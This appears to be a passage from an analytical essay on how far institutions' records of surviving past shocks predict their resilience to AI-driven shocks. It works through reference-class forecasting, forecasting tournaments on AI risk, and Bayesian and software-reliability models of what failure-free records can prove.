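A milder influenza pandemic in 1968 seems to have had a different effect. In *The 1968 Influenza Pandemic and COVID-19 Outcomes*, Taylor, Boulos and Memoli found that American areas with high influenza mortality that year had COVID-19 death rates 1% to 2% lower. The difference is too small to matter much in practice, but it means that experience of influenza has no single effect on how a place copes with a coronavirus.

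Preparing for influenza could even hinder the response to COVID-19. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's strategy dated from 2011, soon after a mild outbreak of swine flu, and was mostly about coping with the effects of a virus that nobody could stop from spreading. The country therefore had little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing in early 2020. Experience with SARS was more useful, because health workers had stopped it by finding and isolating infected people. But this approach suited COVID-19 less well, since people can spread COVID-19 before they feel ill, which was rare with SARS.

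Defences built after one shock can also be too weak for a bigger shock of the same kind. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area. Better risk management generally reduced the harm from the second event. But when the second event was much more hazardous than the first, it almost always did more harm, because it exceeded what the levees and reservoirs could handle. In the two exceptions, heavy investment and better management made the more hazardous event less damaging than the earlier one.

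Ecologists have found a similar limit in forests. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014) report in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* that tropical forests recover faster where disturbances such as hurricanes and droughts have been more frequent, perhaps because the forests have adapted. Cole and colleagues caution that modern human disturbances are often very unlike natural ones, and that other studies have found that recovery slows as human disturbances increase.

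### What carries over

The table compares these cases. "Better" means that those with more or worse experience of the earlier shock tended to do better in the later one.

| Earlier and later shock | How alike they were | Result in the later shock | What probably carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crises of 1998 and 2007–2008 | Different triggers, same loss of funding | Worse | Business model |
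| SARS and COVID-19 | Related viruses, similar control measures | Better | Alertness and skills |
| Influenza of 1918 and COVID-19 | Different viruses, a century apart | Worse | Weak public health, or distrust |
| Two floods or droughts in one area | Same kind, sometimes very different sizes | Better, unless the second was much more hazardous | Levees, reservoirs and plans |
| Successive prehistoric downturns | Often unknown | Better, with doubts about the measure | Learning, or the sturdier communities |

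An earlier shock is informative about a similar later one because both expose the same weak points. Whether the institution does better or worse the second time depends on whether anyone has fixed them. The two financial crises were very alike, and the banks that had suffered most in the first did worst in the second.

People seem more likely to fix a weakness if it hurts them. Hong Kong's government had no reason to want another SARS outbreak, and the city's residents remembered the first one. A bank that relied on short-term funding, by contrast, profited from it in every year without a crisis. This difference may also affect whether an institution fixes its weaknesses after an AI-driven shock. If criminals use AI-generated identities to take out loans, the bank bears the loss and will want better checks. If a faulty AI system leads a benefits office to wrongly reject thousands of people,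 the claimants suffer most of the harm, and the office may carry on much as before.

A business model matters in any shock that hits the same weakness as an earlier one, whatever the cause. Skills carry over less widely, because they help only if the new problem calls for much the same response. Staff who learned to run a hospital on paper during a ransomware attack could do so again if an AI system failed, but that skill would not help against forged medical records.

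Trust may be the strength most likely to carry over from one shock to another, since most emergencies require people to follow advice they can't check for themselves. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found that countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, whereas official preparedness scores made no meaningful difference. They estimate that global infections might have been 40% lower if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, provided that trust was the real cause. But a badly handled shock can destroy trust, as may have happened after 1918, so a country that survived one crisis could enter the next with a public that no longer believes what it is told.

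Slack, or spare capacity, helps with many kinds of shock but is easy to use up. In the studies above, banks with more capital did better in 2007–2008, and countries with more hospital beds had fewer COVID-19 deaths. Capital and beds can help even when nobody foresaw the particular crisis. But reserves can be slow to return. In the prehistoric record, new downturns often began before a population had made up its losses from the last one. Slack is also the only factor discussed here that a recent success can directly reduce, as in the hospital that got through an epidemic by exhausting its nurses.

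## Which past cases AI should be compared with

Anyone using past shocks to predict how institutions will cope with AI has to decide which shocks to include. SARS was an obvious comparison for COVID-19, but no past shock is as similar to AI. People who compare AI with electricity expect a very different future from people who compare it with the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

### A school curriculum and a tram line

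In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that many forecasts are bad because people study the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

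The team's first estimate came from what Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view, which looks at the plan and its obstacles. The expert's memories supplied the outside view, which looks only at how comparable cases ended. Reference-class forecasting makes the outside view into a procedure:

1. Find a set of similar past cases, the reference class. It must be large enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
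2. Work out how often each outcome occurred in that class.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, and depart from it only if there is evidence that the new case is different.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied this to transport. Rail projects had cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. These overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, despite claimed improvements in forecasting methods.

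In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used Flyvbjerg's data to check the budget for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, which made about £320 million. Among the past rail projects used for comparison, half had overrun by 40% or less, and 80% by 57% or less. The tram budget therefore needed to be £357 million (40% above the base cost) to have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million (57% above) to have an 80% chance.

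The city later changed the route, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the final cost. But the project as a whole went much as other rail projects would suggest. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) gives the cost in the 2007 business case as £498 million. The tram opened three years late, on a shortened line, for £776 million. Adjusted for inflation, the overrun was 52%, which is bad but ordinary for rail. The public inquiry's best estimate of the cost was higher, at £835.7 million (Railway Gazette, *Edinburgh tram*).

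### One event, many classes

The planners did use a reference class. In 2005 they classified the tram as "standard civil engineering". In the government study they relied on, that category contained only three projects, all roads. The study suggested adding up to 44%. The planners cut this to 24%, arguing that they were making progress on managing the 237 risks they had identified.

The choice of class matters a great deal, as the same £255 million base cost shows. These budgets use Flyvbjerg's published figures:

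| Class of past projects | Budget with a 50% chance of being enough | Budget with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | £293 million | £337 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | £314 million | £395 million |
| Rail | £357 million | £400 million |

The promoters' figure of £320 million looks fairly cautious compared with road projects and optimistic compared with rail projects. A tram runs on rails, so choosing between those two groups is easy, but a closer match isn't always better. The planners also looked at seven recent light-rail projects in Britain and Ireland, and none had overrun by more than 25%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that light rail is statistically similar to other rail, so comparing the tram only with light rail would throw away useful information.

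The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general difficulty, the reference class problem, in 1949. One event belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. Suppose that 2% of old savings banks fail in a decade, but 20% of banks do so in countries that have just relaxed their banking rules. These two rates don't determine the risk for an old savings bank in such a country. Old banks might be more careful than their new rivals, or their managers might not know how to compete. The class of old savings banks in such countries might contain only three banks, none of which failed, and that is too few for a reliable estimate.

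In 2007 another philosopher, Alan Hájek, argued that every serious account of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency, faces some version of the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't a problem. If probabilities are predictions from models, two reference classes that give different probabilities are no more mysterious than two weather models that disagree about tomorrow. This argument works well for weather, because forecasters can score both models over thousands of days and keep the better one. It is less useful for AI, because there will be few chances to score predictions before they matter.

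### Five comparisons

People have proposed many classes for AI. Five of them make quite different predictions about institutions.

| AI compared with | What this predicts for institutions | Why it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Decades of adjustment, which most institutions survive by changing how they work | AI is a tool with many uses, and organisations are slow to reorganise |
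| Failed predictions of doom | They carry on much as before | Warnings about AI resemble old prophecies |
| Arms races | Rivals cut corners on safety, and agreements come late or not at all | Companies and countries fear falling behind |
| Pandemics | They respond late, and the damage depends on speed and public trust | Harm could cross borders and multiply quickly |
| Encounters between societies of unequal power | Those of the weaker side collapse, or survive under someone else's control | Advanced AI might act more like a rival society than a tool |

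Precedents within each class can also lead to different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent among technologies is electricity, but farming and industry were also new technologies. The economist Robin Hanson points out that the human population doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, while the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated from such jumps to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. If it doubled every two weeks, it would grow eightfold during a parliament's six-week recess. Comparing AI with earlier technologies can therefore imply that institutions have decades to adjust or almost no time, depending on which technologies are chosen.

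Researchers disagree about how often arms races lead to war. The political scientist Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 serious disputes between states in an arms race had led to war. Paul Diehl counted the cases differently a few years later and found that only about a quarter did. People who compare AI development to an arms race mostly worry that competitors will neglect safety, not that they will go to war, and nobody has a comparable count of how often such neglect happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. The Cold War superpowers did sign treaties, which is somewhat encouraging, but those treaties had to bind far fewer parties.

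The same paper quotes the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement compares how much these dangers matter and doesn't claim that AI would spread like a virus. A self-copying cyberattack might spread that way, but a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems would not, and the record of hospitals in 2020 has little bearing on such a transfer.

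Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay in 2020 about conquerors such as Hernán Cortés as precedents for an AI takeover. In these unequal encounters, small groups with somewhat better technology and organisation took control of large, sophisticated states within a few years. Such encounters didn't always end in collapse. Many Indian princes kept their thrones while the British controlled their foreign policy, much as the Roman Senate outlived its power, and Japan kept its independence by rebuilding its government. Smallpox was also responsible for much of Cortés's success. This class of cases also has a survivorship bias, because the invaders who won are better remembered. Far fewer people have heard of the battle at Tunmen, where a Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese in 1521, the year Cortés took the Aztec capital.

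### What failed prophecies are evidence of

The comparison with failed predictions of doom needs separate treatment because it is partly about the people who make them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* recounts Ryan Briggs's point that many people have predicted the end of the world, or its transformation by superior beings, and all have been wrong so far.

Past failed prophecies of doom are a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone is predicting doom, but a poor reason to dismiss the arguments. If 200 such prophecies have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of coming true. But a smoke alarm that has gone off 200 times for no reason doesn't make a house less likely to burn down. It only gives people a reason to ignore the next alarm. How much a warning should change the listener's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is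 how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. For a preacher who announces the end of the world every spring, the ratio is 1, so the listener's estimate should stay where other evidence had put it. The ratio is probably higher for AI researchers who warn about their own work, though some of them would presumably give the same warning either way.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* lists replies along these lines, including that modern arguments are more sophisticated and that religious predictions are no evidence about secular ones. It favors the anthropic reply, that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, but that reply has the weaknesses Thomas found in the anthropic shadow.

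In the comments, Briggs defended the narrower claim that the close match between the story of AI risk and messianic prophecy is "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". Briggs also passed on Jason Wagner's alternative explanation that the danger could be real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know.

For institutions, the relevant predictions are that a particular state or bank would fail, not that the world would end. People have often predicted such failures, sometimes correctly. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The country lasted until 1991, and the war with China that Amalrik expected to destroy it never came, so it is debatable whether his prediction was correct.

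### Reference class tennis

With so many reference classes available, people can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, calls such disputes "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One person had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, someone can claim afterwards that AI was obviously similar to the cases they chose.

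Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, works for homework. Students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and when asked about earlier essays, they said that one day was usual. Essays are similar enough that past ones reveal a lot about the next. That doesn't show the method works for self-improving AI, which resembles farming much less than one essay resembles another. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be weak and vague.

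Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to portray his growth projection as an attempt to end the discussion, since he had engaged with the other arguments at length. He argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the grounding of one's concepts matters most. In his view, "farming" has a much stronger track record as a concept for explaining growth than "self-improving" does. Hanson also took past contacts between societies as the obvious comparison for meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improved, and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

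Yudkowsky seems right that no set of past cases resembles AI as closely as past essays resemble the next one. But causal reasoning has a bad record too. The Edinburgh planners had a detailed causal model of their project, including 237 risks, and it misled them more than a crude average of old railways would have.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) wants people to stop using the phrase “outside view” and name the method they are using instead. The phrase originally meant reference-class forecasting, but people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts or feeling that an idea sounds weird. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and thinks the phrase's good reputation gives the other methods undeserved credibility. Comparing AI with a new intelligent species, for instance, is an analogy, which is like a reference class with a smaller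 sample and looser similarities. A critical reviewer answered that many words are misused and still useful, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo found this milder advice sensible but kept the original recommendation.

By that standard, most of the five comparisons in the table are analogies. None has a list of cases that its users agreed on beforehand and a count of how many institutions failed.

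### Averaging over several classes

When no single class of past cases is clearly the right comparison, we can use several. For example, no one has built a fleet of fusion power plants, so planners have no direct precedent. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they combine figures from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects, which are similarly new or complex.

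There is a mathematical case for doing this. Let pᵢ be the chance of failure that class i suggests, wᵢ the weight an observer gives that class, and p̄ the weighted average. Let y be 1 if the institution fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then, whatever happens,

(p̄ − y)² ≤ Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)²

So the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the separate forecasts. On this measure, averaging does at least as well as picking a single class at random using the same weights. An observer would do better still by using the right class, but nobody knows which one that is.

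Suppose an observer gives technologies a weight of 60%, pandemics 30% and unequal encounters, such as the conquest of Mexico, 10%. The observer thinks these classes imply a 1%, 10% and 60% chance, respectively, that some institution will fail. The weighted average is 9.6%, and 6 points of that come from unequal encounters, the class with the least weight. Moving another 10 points of weight from technologies to unequal encounters raises the average to 15.5%, so people who disagree about which class fits AI will still disagree about the weights. Averaging does rule out some estimates, because anyone who gives unequal encounters a 10% weight and accepts the 60% figure must put the risk at 6% or more.

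Kokotajlo criticises averaging outside and inside views with intuitive weights, and denies that research on forecasting recommends it, but still sees a place for combining methods. For institutions, it may often be better to use different reference classes for different parts of the question than to blend them. For example, electricity could be a decent guide to how quickly hospitals reorganise around AI, while arms races could be a better guide to how carefully companies test it.

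### The 2022 tournament

If choosing reference classes is a skill, people who have it should forecast better. Superforecasters have an unusually good record on short-term questions, mostly about world events, and are known for starting from base rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months. They worked through dozens of questions, first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. It treats the results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but warns that superforecasters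 and experts disagreed substantially.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers partly rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This is a reasonable substitute, but it can't show whether all of them are wrong.

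In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics had started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

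*Why They Disagree* (2025) reports a similar pattern among prominent optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, who differed mainly over causes and predictions and much less over values. Knowledge may also play a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. This could be because reading about the risks makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

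### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities over the next year or two are much easier to check. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

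Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, was more bullish than most but still underestimated its progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, but it could do so by April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

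These misses are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Choosing the wrong reference class, whether the past year or the years before it, could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on the test that matters most for a bank or a power company, Cybench, which measures hacking skills. Forecasters expected 62%, and AI reached 82%.

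### Speed and response

Todd's results are strong evidence against using slow historical change as the reference class for AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that AI would be able to take over most hacking by 2030, and a 5% chance that this would bring down a country's payment system if it happened. Ignoring other causes, the risk to the payment system was 1%. If faster progress raises the 20% to 80%, the risk becomes 4%. The 5% stays the same because it was a judgment about banks and regulators, which AI's scores on maths tests can't show to be wrong.

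The 5% estimate might still have to change. If it was based on banks having five years to prepare and they get two, then speed also affects their response. Raising the estimate to 15% would bring the total risk to 12%, but justifying that increase requires evidence about how long banks take to repair their systems.

Forecasters were right about some of the effects on society. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicting the world of 2026. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo overestimated some of the disruption AI would cause, expecting a bigger surge of AI propaganda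 than the one that came and an internet divided into separate ideological camps.

Superforecasters might therefore do better on institutions than on AI itself, since they earned their reputation on questions about governments, elections and wars. But those questions were mostly about the next year or so, when the world was changing at a familiar pace. Forecasts of how institutions will respond to an AI shock are also conditional, meaning that they predict what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to conditional ones.

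## How much a record should count when conditions change

A forecaster who doubts that past shocks resemble AI shocks can still give an institution's record partial weight. The weight depends on how likely the new shock is to test the qualities that got the institution through the old ones. A small model with invented numbers shows how much that likelihood matters.

### A model with a doubt built in

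An institution is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one survives a familiar kind of shock 95% of the time and a weak one 60%, so an observer who hasn't seen its record should give it a 77.5% chance of surviving such a shock. Then it survives five in a row. The probability that it is strong rises to

0.95⁵ / (0.95⁵ + 0.60⁵) = 0.91

and its chance of surviving a sixth familiar shock rises to 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.60, or 91.8%. The record has added 14.3 percentage points.

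The next shock comes from AI, and the observer doesn't know whether it will test the same qualities. Let q be the probability that it will. If it doesn't, suppose that the institution has a 50% chance of surviving, whatever its record. Its overall chance is then

q × 0.918 + (1 − q) × 0.5

Without the record, 0.918 would become 0.775 and the rest would stay the same, so the record adds only 0.143q to the chance of survival. When q is 0.5, five survivals raise that chance from 64% to 71%.

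| q | Chance of surviving the AI shock with no record | After five survivals | After an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 71% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

More survivals can't make up for a low q. An endless run of them would prove that the institution is strong, but that helps only if the new shock tests the same kind of strength. At a q of 0.5, all the survivals after the fifth together add less than two percentage points to the estimated chance of survival, and learning that q is 0.54 would add slightly more. However long the record is, the model gives a 90% chance of survival only if q is about 0.89 or higher.

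The link between American banks' losses in 1998 and in 2007–2008 suggests that q can be well above zero when two crises both cut off banks' funding. No similar study compares an ordinary crisis with an AI-driven one, so for AI both q and the 0.5 are guesses.

### Which number people are arguing about

Several disputes about AI and institutions are about q. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI resembles earlier technologies supports a high q. Elderson's warning about cheap cyberattacks supports a lower one, because banks' past safety depended partly on what an attack cost. The electricity company whose experienced operators have retired has a low q even for an ordinary storm, because the storm would test an AI system that wasn't there before.

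Other disputes are about the 0.5, the chance of survival if the record is irrelevant. *Always Account for Adaptation* predicts that people will improvise, while Bostrom describes inventions that would give them little chance to. The two could make very different forecasts even if they agreed that a technology would test institutions in a completely new way. Raising the chance of survival under an irrelevant record to 0.9 gives an institution with five survivals and a q of 0.5 a 91% chance overall, while lowering it to 0.1 gives 51%. That 40-point gap is more than five times the seven points that the record adds. Evidence about how well an institution improvises could therefore be more useful than a longer list of crises. An institution with a low q may still have good prospects for reasons unrelated to its record.

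People who raise survivorship bias doubt the inference from five survivals to a 91% probability of strength. That inference assumes that the observer didn't pick the institution because it had survived.

The model also assumes that strong and weak institutions do equally well when a shock tests something new. The example of the forest with firebreaks fitted to past sparks suggests that this can be wrong. Suppose strong institutions are so specialised that they survive such a shock only 40% of the time, while weak ones survive 60% of the time. At a q of 0.5, five past survivals would then raise the overall chance of survival only from 64% to 67%. If q were below about 0.36, a good record would lower that chance.

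*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. Ord and colleagues note that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

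Doubt about whether a record still applies matters most for very confident claims. If a regulator calculates from a long record that a bank has a 0.1% chance of failing, but there is a 5% chance that the record no longer applies and the bank's chance of failing is then 50%, the overall risk is about 2.6%. Almost all of that risk comes from the cases where the record doesn't apply.

### What a run without failures can prove

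Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because they often have to approve a system before it has had much time to fail. One of their basic tools requires no beliefs about strong and weak systems. If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing N tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. Engineers find the value of p that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

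(1 − p)^N = 0.05

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure chance. A perfect record against 20 shocks is compatible with a failure chance of up to about 14%, or one in seven. Laplace's rule gives a best estimate of 4.5% for the same record, so the true chance could plausibly be about three times the best estimate.

For longer runs the bound is close to 3/N, which medical researchers call the rule of three. A bound of 1% requires about 300 survivals, and few institutions have faced 300 serious shocks of any kind. An institution that had survived three AI-driven shocks would have a bound of 63%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. The same advice is useful for judging a bank or hospital that prefers not to publicise its failures.

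The shocks also have to be independent. If the 20 shocks were four crises of five closely linked shocks each, the evidence might be worth little more than four survivals, which give a bound of 53%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make assessments of software extremely optimistic. A program with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to get through extensive testing without failing.

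Testing provides the weakest evidence where the required reliability is highest. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the rule that critical systems on airliners should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The rule is reasonable, since even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But as with the Lindy effect, someone with no prior beliefs about a program's reliability would need to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before giving it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

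Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems are that good, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones are. American telephone switches reportedly kept within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers can point to a good record with similar products, but there was no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and a new program may have an important feature that the others lacked. One cautious approach is to estimate the chance that an assumption holds and treat the system as certain to fail if it doesn't. In the model with q, this lowers the chance of survival when the assumption fails from 0.5 to zero, so an institution with five survivals and a q of 0.5 has a 46% chance of surviving instead of 71%.

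Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that its message still holds, but that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests. But as the number of tests grows, doubts about whether the simulation is trustworthy matter more, much as q matters more once a record is long.

### Starting small and expanding

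Engineers can draw more confidence from a record of safe operation if they had good reasons for confidence before testing began. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, study the common practice of using a self-driving vehicle on a small scale and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. They start only from an estimate of the probability, before the vehicle is used, that it has no dangerous design faults, and make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

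If that probability is 90%, a period without accidents justifies at least 94% confidence in getting through five times as many trips without one. If it is 50%, a clean record justifies 95% confidence for only a fifth as many trips as the vehicle has already made. The result depends heavily on the starting belief, which the calculation can't provide. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, count successful use in other environments among the evidence that can support such a belief. An old record can therefore still help under new conditions, but someone has to judge how much.

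Bishop and colleagues also assume that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. They think this is realistic for a truck in a mine, but not yet for cars on public roads, which receive frequent upgrades. Engineers could still count the old record if they showed that each change left the vehicle at least as safe. AI systems in offices seem more like the cars. A supplier may replace the model behind a benefits agency's software every few months, and the agency may have no way to show that the new model is at least as safe for its purposes.

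Rapid growth also shortens the time for which a clean record justifies confidence. Suppose the total number of claims that the agency's AI system has handled doubles every month. Even if its clean record justifies confidence in how it will handle about five times that many more claims, those claims will arrive within about two and a half months, however long the system has been running.

### When the pattern of use changes

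On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which made one number too large for the program to convert, and the computer shut itself down. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down too. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

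The software's good record was accurate, but it came from flights that had never produced such a large number. Nobody had tested the equipment with the new flight path, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the fault.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how much a record without failures counts when the mix of demands on a system changes. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five kinds, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its chance of failure. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound rises 40-fold, to 4%. Six tests provide very little evidence about how the system handles such demands, but this had little effect on the bound while they were rare.

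The same method applies to a hypothetical bank that has survived 19 financial shocks and one shutdown of its computers. If future shocks come in the same proportions, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 14%. If AI changes the mix so that half of future shocks are computer shutdowns, the bound rises to about 48%. If all 20 past shocks had been financial, the bound would be 57% under that new mix, because the record would not rule out the bank failing in every shutdown.

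In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, engineers can fix most of the problem by running 300 more tests of the rare kind, which keeps the bound at about 0.2% even after the change. They can do this because they have a list of the possible demands and can create each one. For AI, nobody knows what share of future shocks will be cyberattacks, floods of false applications or sudden job losses. Some shocks may also be of a kind nobody has listed.

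### Which causes carry over

Researchers can count a system's failures without knowing why it survived, but knowing why can make an old record more useful. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a causal finding from one setting can be applied to another. Researchers first draw a diagram of the steps by which the cause produces its effect, then mark every step that might work differently in the new setting. The finding carries over if they can replace whatever the marked steps affect with observations from the new setting and take the rest from the original study, but nothing carries over if every step might be different.

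Emergency lending by central banks is a good example because its effect is unusually well documented. In 1930 the northern half of Mississippi was in the St. Louis Federal Reserve district and the southern half was in Atlanta's. When depositors panicked that autumn, the Atlanta Fed lent quickly to banks in need and the St. Louis Fed didn't. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares the two halves, which had the same state laws and similar cotton-growing economies. Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by 10% in Atlanta's half and 19% in St. Louis's. *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) extends the comparison along the border of Atlanta's whole district and finds that such lending reduced bank suspensions by 32% to 48%.

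Suppose a central bank wants to know whether emergency lending would work in a run set off by AI-generated rumours. Some differences from 1930 are fairly easy to adjust for. If lending helped small banks more than large ones, researchers can take the effect for each size of bank and weight it by today's mix of sizes. This works only if size itself caused the difference. If small banks in 1930 benefited more because their depositors were farmers, small banks today might respond quite differently.

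Speed is a bigger difference. Lending helps only if the cash arrives before depositors have emptied the bank. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the bank's staff worked through the night to arrange a loan while online withdrawal requests piled up. By morning the bank expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion that day, more than it could have covered even by pledging all its available collateral.

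If this is the only step that has changed, the old finding is still useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of banks survive a run if they get cash in time and 60% survive if they don't. In 1930, 90% of the banks in a district that lent freely got it in time, but today only 40% would. The survival rate with emergency lending was then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%

and today it would be

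0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 74%

Researchers could reuse the 95% and the 60% from the old panic and measure only the 40% today, for example by timing how long banks take to borrow. Lending would still have an effect, but it would be less than half as large as before.

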